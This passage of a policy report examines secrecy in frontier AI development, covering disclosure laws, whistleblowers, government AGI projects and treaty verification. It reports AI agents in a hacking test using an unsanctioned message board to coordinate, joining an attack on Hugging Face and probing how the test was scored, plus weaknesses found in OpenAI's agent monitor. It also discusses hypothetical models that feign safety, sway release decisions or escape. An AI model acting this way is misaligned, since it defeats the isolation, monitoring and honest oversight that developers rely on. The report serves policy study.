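rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computing)

If experiment computing stays on its old trend, tripling the rate requires nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, she gets four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. By comparison, Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

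The match proves little. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who feel twelve times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Cotra's result is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour counted for a third and experiments for two-thirds, tripling the rate of software progress would require 27 times as much labour. Anthropic may have data that would narrow the estimate, but McCandlish said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

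### OpenAI publishes its training record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released data of a kind that companies usually keep private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

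loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

OpenAI measured pretraining loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. Assuming natural logarithms, a typical correct token becomes about 2% more probable each year at the old rate and 17% at the new one.

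The chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and includes one unreleased model, which METR left out of its calculation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare openness from a company that keeps its methods closed. Customers had been using several of these models for months, but nobody outside OpenAI could see the change of pace until the company published the measurements, about nine months after the change began.

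Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. OpenAI had made most of its progress in later stages of training, which loss does not reflect. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code was small.

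The sudden fall may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to build larger pretrained models for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of saved-up research and spare computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Such a backlog would make the loss curve bend sharply without any help from automated researchers. The bend would also be temporary, so loss figures for the next few models should help settle the matter if OpenAI keeps publishing them.

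Twelve days later Anthropic released its own curve. Kaplan (2026) said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company was responding in kind. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and had no inside knowledge, as saying he strongly suspected that the unredacted METR assessment contained similar figures. If he is right, Anthropic published information in December that it had considered too sensitive in early November. Companies may be more willing to share such data once a rival has done so.

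### Findings, budgets and training methods

Companies also withhold discoveries made with their models. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. They had told the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. *The New York Times* had reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted them to pause this research. Foreign governments can learn from the statement that the companies are hiding something and roughly what it concerns, whereas Georgii Flerov had to infer that Britain and America were working on fission from the absence of papers about it in journals.

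Secrecy about weaknesses is easier to justify than secrecy about data on the pace of research, because a published weakness could be exploited at once. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the work, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

Governments keep some of their AI work classified. The US government approved a secret $9 billion package to get AI chips and infrastructure for intelligence agencies such as the NSA and the CIA, according to OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns*, an automatically generated summary of news reports. The agencies were short of chips and depended on Anthropic's models, even though the government had officially blacklisted the company. That suggests the agencies were buying AI from companies and were not secretly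 ahead of them. The package also shows that a secret budget several times the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, before adjusting for inflation, can still reach the newspapers.

Companies have become less open about their public models, too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the average score on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Stanford found that the most capable models were now the least transparent. The index measures how much companies disclose about their models, not whether the gap between internal and public models has grown. But outsiders who don't know how a company built its last model will find it harder to guess what the next one can do.

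### When the developer did not know

In July 2026, OpenAI itself did not know what AI agents were doing during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Hundreds of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and collaboration, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been on the board. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

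This shows that a company can run many agents without knowing that they are working together. It was still far from a secret takeover by an AI like Agent-4, since the agents had no evident long-term plan and their attack soon became public. Bot Mutiny reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system OpenAI used that month to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

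Rules that require companies to report what they know would not have been enough to reveal this.

### How well the scenarios fit

In *AI 2027*, the public first learns of Agent-4 from a whistleblower. Real companies have so far been more open about which models exist. OpenAI advertised what its unreleased models could do in mathematics, and Anthropic described the dangers of Mythos at length. Both had something to gain, because an impressive unreleased model attracts investors, customers and researchers.

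Knowledge is also less concentrated inside these companies than Kokotajlo expected. In his account, a few teams work with the best systems in a sealed-off part of the company. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models from when most employees had access, which implies that most employees eventually got it. One researcher told METR that, with AI's help, people now tried far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because they took a day or two to set up. With so many people using the models, Anthropic would have trouble keeping a very powerful one secret for long.

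The scenarios have been more accurate about research speed. Staff may notice that their own work is faster, but only a few people see the company-wide figures, and almost nobody outside does. In August, readers of Anthropic's public report knew that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two, while METR knew that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. That difference would matter to a government trying to judge whether it had months or years to prepare.

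Secrecy explains only part of the surprise. Mowshowitz complains that the companies had long warned about fast progress and people did not believe them. About six weeks before METR's assessment, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders may have discounted the companies' statements because they sounded like advertising, and given more weight to an independent evaluator's assessment even though the evidence was blacked out.

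### Projects that nobody has noticed

The record consists almost entirely of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps only because these two companies publish the most. The xAI models became known through one person's mistake. A company that announced nothing, invited no evaluators and had no leaks would not appear in the table, and neither would a classified government project.

The lack of any sign of such a project is some evidence against it. How much depends on the chance that it would have escaped notice. Suppose someone starts with a 5% belief that a covert AGI project exists, and thinks such a project would stay hidden 80% of the time. After a search finds nothing, the probability is:

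(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 4%

If the project would stay hidden only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.5%. The cases from 2025 and 2026 can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they include only models that somebody announced, leaked or measured.

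## Rules proposed or enacted against secret development

Most of what outsiders learned about unreleased models in 2025 and 2026 came from voluntary company disclosures or leaks. Kokotajlo wants companies to have less choice about what they disclose. In the AI Futures Project essay on secret AGI, he asks chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret, even if they find that they could. He also proposes commitments and regulations that would make the promise hard to break. These measures would inform different people and could fail in different ways.

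| Proposal | Who would learn, and when | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Post the best internal test scores on a public leaderboard | Everyone, once a model reaches an agreed score | The company avoids running the tests, or the model does badly on purpose |
| Give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to internal models | Researchers, while the company is still using the models | A model behaves well because it knows outsiders are watching |
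| Publish a safety case and keep it up to date | Everyone, as the company's models change | The company blacks out the evidence |
| Let employees criticise the safety case without approval | Everyone, as soon as an employee speaks | Employees fear for their jobs, or too few of them know enough |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

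Of these rules, giving researchers access would change the most. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to judge whether a secret AGI is safe, and giving 10,000 researchers access would multiply that number by a few hundred. They could use the model but not copy it. Kokotajlo concedes that the same few leaders would still make the decisions, though they would hear from many more critics first. Disclosure would stop a reckless company only if someone who learned of the danger had the power to intervene.

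Kokotajlo had made some of these proposals in *Time* magazine in 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is more wary of regulation. They wanted companies to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, publish safety cases and the goals they train models to have, and protect whistleblowers.

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed a longer list of disclosures, including how much better a company's internal models are than its public ones and how often humans check the research that AI does. The institute wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily, and would make only information about risk management compulsory. It argues that publishing most industry-wide trends would help neither American nor Chinese companies much, because the leading ones already understand them. It would let companies withhold real breakthroughs. That exception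 could be large, since Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting most of what METR had found most informative.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, concludes that some existing rules could in theory cover internal models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that most duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, which leaves a loophole for internal use. Internal use also creates none of the public pressure that often leads companies to fix problems exposed by a release.

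### What three state laws require

In the US, President Biden's 2023 executive order set rules that applied before a model's release. Companies had to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of their safety tests. The order never required any particular test, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that apply to models above the same threshold. The earliest, California's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. Every three months, these developers must also send a state office a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

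New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is closely related, as is Illinois's SB 315. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois column below uses a version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before the governor signed it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
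| Alternative to the three-month schedule | Any reasonable one the company sets | One the office accepts | One the agency accepts |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Section protecting whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

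Only a few state officials would see the summaries, because all three laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests, though New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California's law allows officials to share incident reports and employees' complaints with the legislature and the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries.

California requires companies to publish a report on a particular model only when they make it available to others. It therefore did not require Anthropic to publish anything about Mythos during the six weeks between the model's first internal use and its announcement.

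A summary could also arrive too late. At the pace OpenBrain reaches in September 2027 in AI 2027, three months of research would produce about 13 years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The summary would not have to mention that progress, because the laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, an AI committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an AI escaping control. A chief executive's use of an obedient AI to gain political power might not meet this definition.

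Most of these duties do not apply to small projects. A company with investors but no revenue does not count as a large developer, however many chips it owns. The brain-like AI that Byrnes describes might need 2 × 10²² calculations, 1/5,000 of the threshold. A secret federal project would have a separate exemption, because the laws exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. If spies steal a model, the developer must report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury, or another listed harm. The Institute for Progress concludes that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident in which its agents attacked other companies' systems.

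A company could also break the rules without anyone noticing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the California law because its enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require independent audits. The auditor may read unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not how capable its models are, so a company with a vague framework could pass the audit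 while hiding an intelligence explosion.

All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception matters when an AI has deceived its developers. When OpenBrain tells the president that its models are obedient, it believes this, so a ban on lying would not have helped him.

### Brussels and Washington

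The European Union's AI Act might cover models used only inside the company that developed them, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* treats this as an open question. The Act could exclude them because it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market or into service. However, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU, which supports a broader reading. Even on that reading, an American company might avoid the Act by using the system only in the United States.

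Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. This could inform the European Commission earlier than a rule that began at release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models it does not cover. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

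In December 2026, the US Congress had several bills before it but had passed none. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, a requirement much like those in the state laws. The Institute for Progress also describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which comes closer to addressing an intelligence explosion. It would require a report when an internal model "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research, but only if the model does this "when unprompted". Read literally, that condition would exclude a model that does all of a company's research because the staff told it to.

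Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Evaluators inside a company could learn about a model during its training, without waiting for a summary or a leak. They are the remedy best suited to a fast takeoff, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

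The evaluators might also keep the secret. Kokotajlo expects an AGI company to share its plans with the White House. If evaluators could report only to officials who wanted to protect the project, Congress and the public would be no better informed.

### Employees who speak

When a company's leaders want to hide something, regulators may depend on an employee to report it. California's law bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

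These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that AI had taken over the company's research would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but training AGI in secret might not be illegal.

The protection also covers only disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The whistleblower in AI 2027 goes to *The New York Times* instead.

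On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

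The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replies that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. A company can have good reasons to control what confidential information evaluators receive. But evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, and METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews. If employees become afraid to speak frankly, an evaluator may reach a reassuring conclusion because nobody mentioned the problem.

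The case also shows a gap in California's law. Safety researchers may well count as protected employees, but METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so the law would not obviously protect researchers who told METR about a danger. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would better protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of the law or dangers to the public, but Congress has not passed it.

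### Could delaying a release make things worse?

Many safety rules require a company to test a model before releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this requirement can be harmful if the company keeps using the model internally in the meantime.

Suppose a company uses one model to build a more capable successor that is able and willing to take over the world once it is public. The essay argues that testing the successor just before release is too late, because the older model has already shaped the successor's goals. A successor that capable might pretend to be safe, influence the decision about its release, or escape. Rivalry with other companies or countries would also make its developer eager to use it. It would be better to intervene before the first model starts doing AI research.

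Delaying release also gives the public less time to understand what AI can do, limits safety researchers outside the company to studying weaker models, and increases the company's power over everyone else. The essay therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. If a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the essay suggests that the company release it to the public before using it for its own research.

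The most obvious objection is that criminals and terrorists would get the model too. The essay accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because gradual releases help people learn about the dangers and let more defenders prepare. It also argues that attackers probably have a greater advantage with biological weapons than with cyberattacks, where a model that refuses dangerous requests is more likely to hinder defenders as well.

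Some people might prefer a permanent gap, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. Project Glasswing did something similar when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos. The essay concedes that this might be the best way to prevent misuse, but it would cost companies a lot of money and require great discipline. If a much stronger model later became public all at once, society might be less prepared for it than after a series of smaller steps.

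Release also helps rivals, which is plausibly its biggest drawback, according to the essay. Competitors can use a public model for their own research or train cheaper models to imitate it. This would speed up AI development and shrink the top developer's lead, leaving less time for caution. A developer could try to block requests that would help with advanced AI research, and Anthropic has begun to do so. But if the blocking works, only the developer can use the model for that research, so that part of the internal–public gap remains.

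The essay's author is "far from confident" that rules that delay release do more harm than good. The argument against such rules is weaker for California's law than for the MONITOR Act, because a Californian developer can publish the required report on the day of release. A government review could last months, and unless it also limited internal use, the company could spend those months building the next model.

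### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about China learning too much about AGI development than about the public being underinformed. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no startup can handle superintelligence. Elsewhere in the series, he argues that AI companies treat security as an afterthought and need to protect their research methods as well as their models.

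Harris and Harris (2025) make a similar case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the consultancy Gladstone AI and based on interviews with more than 100 specialists. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Insiders told them that other states were regularly stealing trained models. One researcher described a joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

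Harris and Harris fear that an American company will get close to superintelligence, China will steal what it needs and then sabotage the company, and Chinese developers will finish first. In that case, racing ahead would gain the United States nothing. They want the government to start building secure data centres soon, because some of the equipment takes years to replace.

Much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous sources, and parts of it are redacted, so readers cannot check how often thefts occurred. Some interviewees also work in security and may be inclined to see threats. But even one theft could be enough to create the danger.

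The threat of theft is a good reason to protect trained models and research methods, but a weaker reason to hide test scores or safety cases, which would not let a rival run the model. Scores could still help a spy choose which company to target, or frighten a government into sabotage. But if China has already penetrated the companies, keeping the scores from the American public hides little from China. Harris and Harris themselves say that China may sometimes know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government does, partly because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies.

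Kokotajlo's proposal to admit 10,000 researchers is harder to reconcile with strict security. Even without copying the model, some of them could train another one on its answers. Restricting each person's use would reduce that risk but also make hidden flaws harder to find.

Secrecy can also hide bad security. Harris and Harris report that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its precautions against theft. They also quote a former researcher who said companies were cracking down on staff suspected of talking to the government. Employees who want better protection for secrets may therefore need the same right to speak as those who want more openness.

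Others who take the Chinese threat seriously oppose a crash programme. Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, reports that three people argued against such a US project: Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI; and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, warns that China might retaliate rather than wait for the United States to win.

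### Who would oversee a government project?

A government project might be more secure than a company's, but it could be secret from nearly everyone. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an oversight system based mostly on existing American institutions.

| Who | What they would do |
|---|---|
| Board of civilian technical experts | Approve or block large training runs and internal uses of AI |
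| Audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general | Check that staff follow safety rules and that the rules work |
| Risk-monitoring team | Estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step |
| Technical staff | Report dangerous capabilities and stop a training run in an emergency |
| President | Order an immediate halt |

The board would have real power, unlike the scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's leaders on how to use the bomb. It would vote before a training run, after the first stage of training, before a model is used internally, and before it is given new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects these rules to lead to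 pauses.

Information would have to reach the board quickly. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the effective computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever it showed a listed capability. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

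Any technical employee could stop a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so that it could not persuade them to let the run continue. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Letting any technical employee stop a run creates a risk of sabotage, but waiting for permission could be worse if a model improved within hours.

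Employees who disagreed with their superiors could take the dispute to an independent panel, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Current law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be impossible to prove for a system nobody fully understands. The paper suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

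These measures would mostly inform the project's leaders and the president. Congress could learn more from an inspector general, and the public might see reports with the classified parts removed. A president could not create the board as proposed while hiding the project from Congress, because Congress would have to pass a law giving the board authority. Passing that law would reveal the project's existence, but not necessarily its progress.

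The board might also become too loyal to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse points to an existing nuclear safety board as a model for appointments. The president nominates its members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five can belong to the same party. Her board would judge only whether a system was safe, and other officials would decide how to use it. This limits the board's power, but it also means the board could not stop a president from using a safe, obedient AGI to take control of the country.

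Forethought suggests sharing control among several democratic governments, because the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. Suppose each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into a dictatorship, and all of them would have to agree. With one leader the risk is 20%, while with four it is:

0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16%

The calculation assumes that the leaders' choices are independent. They would not be if the same political movement won power in several countries, or if all four leaders took advice from the same deceptive AI. Requiring several governments to agree should still make a dictatorship less likely. More governments would also know what was happening in a multinational project, though a leak would be more likely because more officials would know its secrets.

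Forethought wants the countries in a joint AGI project to agree on temporary rules and renegotiate them later, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would not threaten their sovereignty, so they would have less reason to steal its models or attack it. They could judge those promises only if the project disclosed enough about what it was building.

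## Estimates of whether a state could hide an AGI project from a treaty partner

No court or police force could make two rival governments keep an agreement to slow AI down. Each would worry that the other was secretly continuing and would reach superintelligence first. If a cheater could finish before anyone noticed, keeping the agreement would be reckless. Even a false rumour of cheating might restart the race. Any such agreement therefore has to be judged by how well it guards against secret projects.

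An agreement can survive some cheating if a hidden project is slow enough:

time to finish > time until discovery + time to respond

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how slow a hidden project would be under AI 2040, its plan for a deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect early in 2030, when superintelligence is about a year away. The two governments then let AI advance gradually until 2040. Throughout that decade, each needs to be confident that the other is not secretly doing the remaining year of work.

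### How many chips could a state hide?

*Introducing Plan A* proposes sending AI chips to data centres that both countries could audit, and estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of all AI chips. New chips would be fairly easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The estimate is also based on inspectors using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia to find existing chips outside the giant data centres.

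A covert project would depend on undetected chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research, a reader quotes the group's estimate for a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal. Such an effort would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The comments also give a central estimate of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, but the hidden project in the scenario has only about 500,000.

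To compare these numbers, we need to know how many chips the world has. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If the total kept growing by a factor of 2.25 each year, the rate in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, it would reach 450 million by the start of 2030, around the time of the pause.

| Estimate | If the world has 200 million H100e | If the world has 450 million H100e |
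|---|---|---|
| Scenario's hidden project: 500,000 H100e | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Central estimate: 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 0.33% |
| Chinese diversion: 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 450,000 to 6.3 million |
| Chips that inspectors cannot trace: 1.5% | 3 million | 6.8 million |

The figures are compatible, but some assume much more successful cheating than others. The 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's interval, while the project in the scenario is near the bottom. Someone who read only the scenario might underestimate how many chips a cheater could have. However, one of the plan's authors notes that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". It estimates what China could divert, and the United States might still find the project later.

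Smuggling suggests how incomplete chip records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power, but indictments and news reports provide evidence for only about 300,000. AI 2027's forecast implies a world total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the smuggled chips would have been about 3% of the total, twice the share that the inspectors in the plan expect to lose.

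But inspectors might find many of these chips. The smugglers had to hide them only from the American government, whereas the deal would require China to declare them. China would have trouble leaving out any in large commercial data centres. By 2029, 660,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of the world total. The smuggling estimate is a good reason to start tracking chips before a deal, but it does not show that the 98.5% figure is wrong.

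### How much slower would a hidden project be?

The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having ten times less computing power would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e are used for AI research. A hidden project with 500,000 has 200 times less than that. If the relation holds over such a wide range, then:

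slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

A year's work would take the hidden project 62 years. Replacing the 6 with 3.5 gives 18 years, and replacing it with 8 gives 120.

*Introducing Plan A* estimates a much shorter delay, "somewhere north of a decade". A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement calculated from the scenario that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044, 14 years after the pause, and couldn't see why one year of work should take so long. Judging by the calculation above, 14 years seems too short.

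Part of the answer is that the result depends on how many chips the project has and whose research we compare it with.

| Hidden project | Disadvantage in computing power | Time to do one year's work | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e, compared with all AI research | 200 times | 62 years | 18 to 120 years |
| 1.5 million H100e, compared with all AI research | 67 times | 26 years | 10 to 44 years |
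| 3 million H100e, compared with all AI research | 33 times | 15 years | 7 to 24 years |
| A project compared with one leading company | 30 times | 14 years | 6 to 22 years |

*Introducing Plan A* gives its estimate for a cheater with 1.5% of the world's chips, or 3 million H100e, and the calculation gives 15 years for a project of that size. For smaller projects, a single company is probably a fairer comparison than the whole world, because competing companies repeat many of one another's experiments. One of the plan's authors says a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal, which would be true of the scenario's project if a leading company had 15 million H100e. The calculation then gives 14 years, which happens to match the date in the scenario, although the group's own model is more complicated.

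Published algorithms would shorten the delay further. The plan requires companies to publish their research, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work and nobody gains by hoarding discoveries. A covert project could then use the world's best methods without repeating the experiments behind them, though it couldn't copy the world's chips. The plan is therefore designed to get most progress from adding chips and to slow the search for better algorithms.

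The central estimate of 14 years is longer than the ten-year deal. But at the low end of the interval, six years, the cheater would have a superintelligence in 2036, four years before the plan allows one. The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty here comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

Chip failures, model theft and the timing of the deal could also change the estimate. A reader suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use, so a project that couldn't replace them would have few left by 2044. But a cheater that stole a trained model could skip much of the work, and the AI Futures Project is unsure whether anyone will be able to tell early on that such thefts can be prevented. One author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had automated programming, deep into an intelligence explosion.

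The paper's best guess is that a project like this has about a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts, undetected, before 2040. Its estimate that the deal will collapse or become much weaker by then is much higher, at about 50%. Past nuclear agreements give some support for that worry. The START treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, but the 2015 agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

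### What could give it away?

A slow project is easier to catch because others have longer to look. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding it each year. A project that finishes in one year has an 80% chance of staying hidden, while one that needs 14 years has a chance of:

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4%

The secret nuclear and biological programmes described earlier stayed hidden for between two and 16 years. Detection that slow would still catch most projects that take 14 years.

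| Source of evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Illegal sales leave gaps |
| Electricity use | Unexplained demand | Some factories use as much |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and power equipment | The images do not show what computers are doing |
| Inspections and monitoring devices | How declared chips are being used | Inspectors have to know about the site |
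| Informants and interviews | What a site is for | Someone who knows has to talk |

Advisers to the United Nations (2025) describe computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because advanced AI needs so much of it. Governments could control where chips go or redesign them to help enforce the rules. For example, a chip might report its location or send an alert when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose.

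By published figures, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts of power, so the scenario's hidden project would need about 650 megawatts if it used H100s. That is more than twice the power of xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, which used as much electricity as 250,000 households.

Newer chips would make such a project less conspicuous. The computing power AI supercomputers get per watt has been growing 34% a year. At that rate, the project's power needs would fall from 650 megawatts to about 200 in four years, so inspectors who looked only for sites as large as Colossus could miss it.

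The published estimates are about Chinese cheating, but China would also have to worry about American cheating. Before the deal, the United States would have about 80% of the world's AI chips and China about 8%, according to figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Diverting 1.5 million H100-equivalents would take about 9% of China's stock, and the same share of the American stock would be 15 million. With 15 million, the United States could do a year's worth of the world's AI research in less than five years. That many H100s would also need about 20 gigawatts, so Chinese inspectors would have much more to look for.

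Researchers have made more progress on the separate problem of checking declared sites. They have identified six largely independent ways to check data centres with thousands of advanced chips, including security features inside the chips and separate devices attached to them. If one method failed, others might still work. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary equipment would take one or two years to develop and add no more than 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

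*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also concludes that workable approaches to verification exist and that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. Harack is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because states would be very reluctant to let rivals examine them. An agreement might therefore be able to cover the data centres that train an AGI but not every weapon that uses AI.

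Monitoring declared chips would also make hidden ones less useful. In the scenario, the public can use AI systems as good as top human experts by the mid-2030s. A covert project would want such systems to do its research, but inspectors could notice if it used the legal versions. To detect this use, governments would need access to a great deal of what people ask AI to do.

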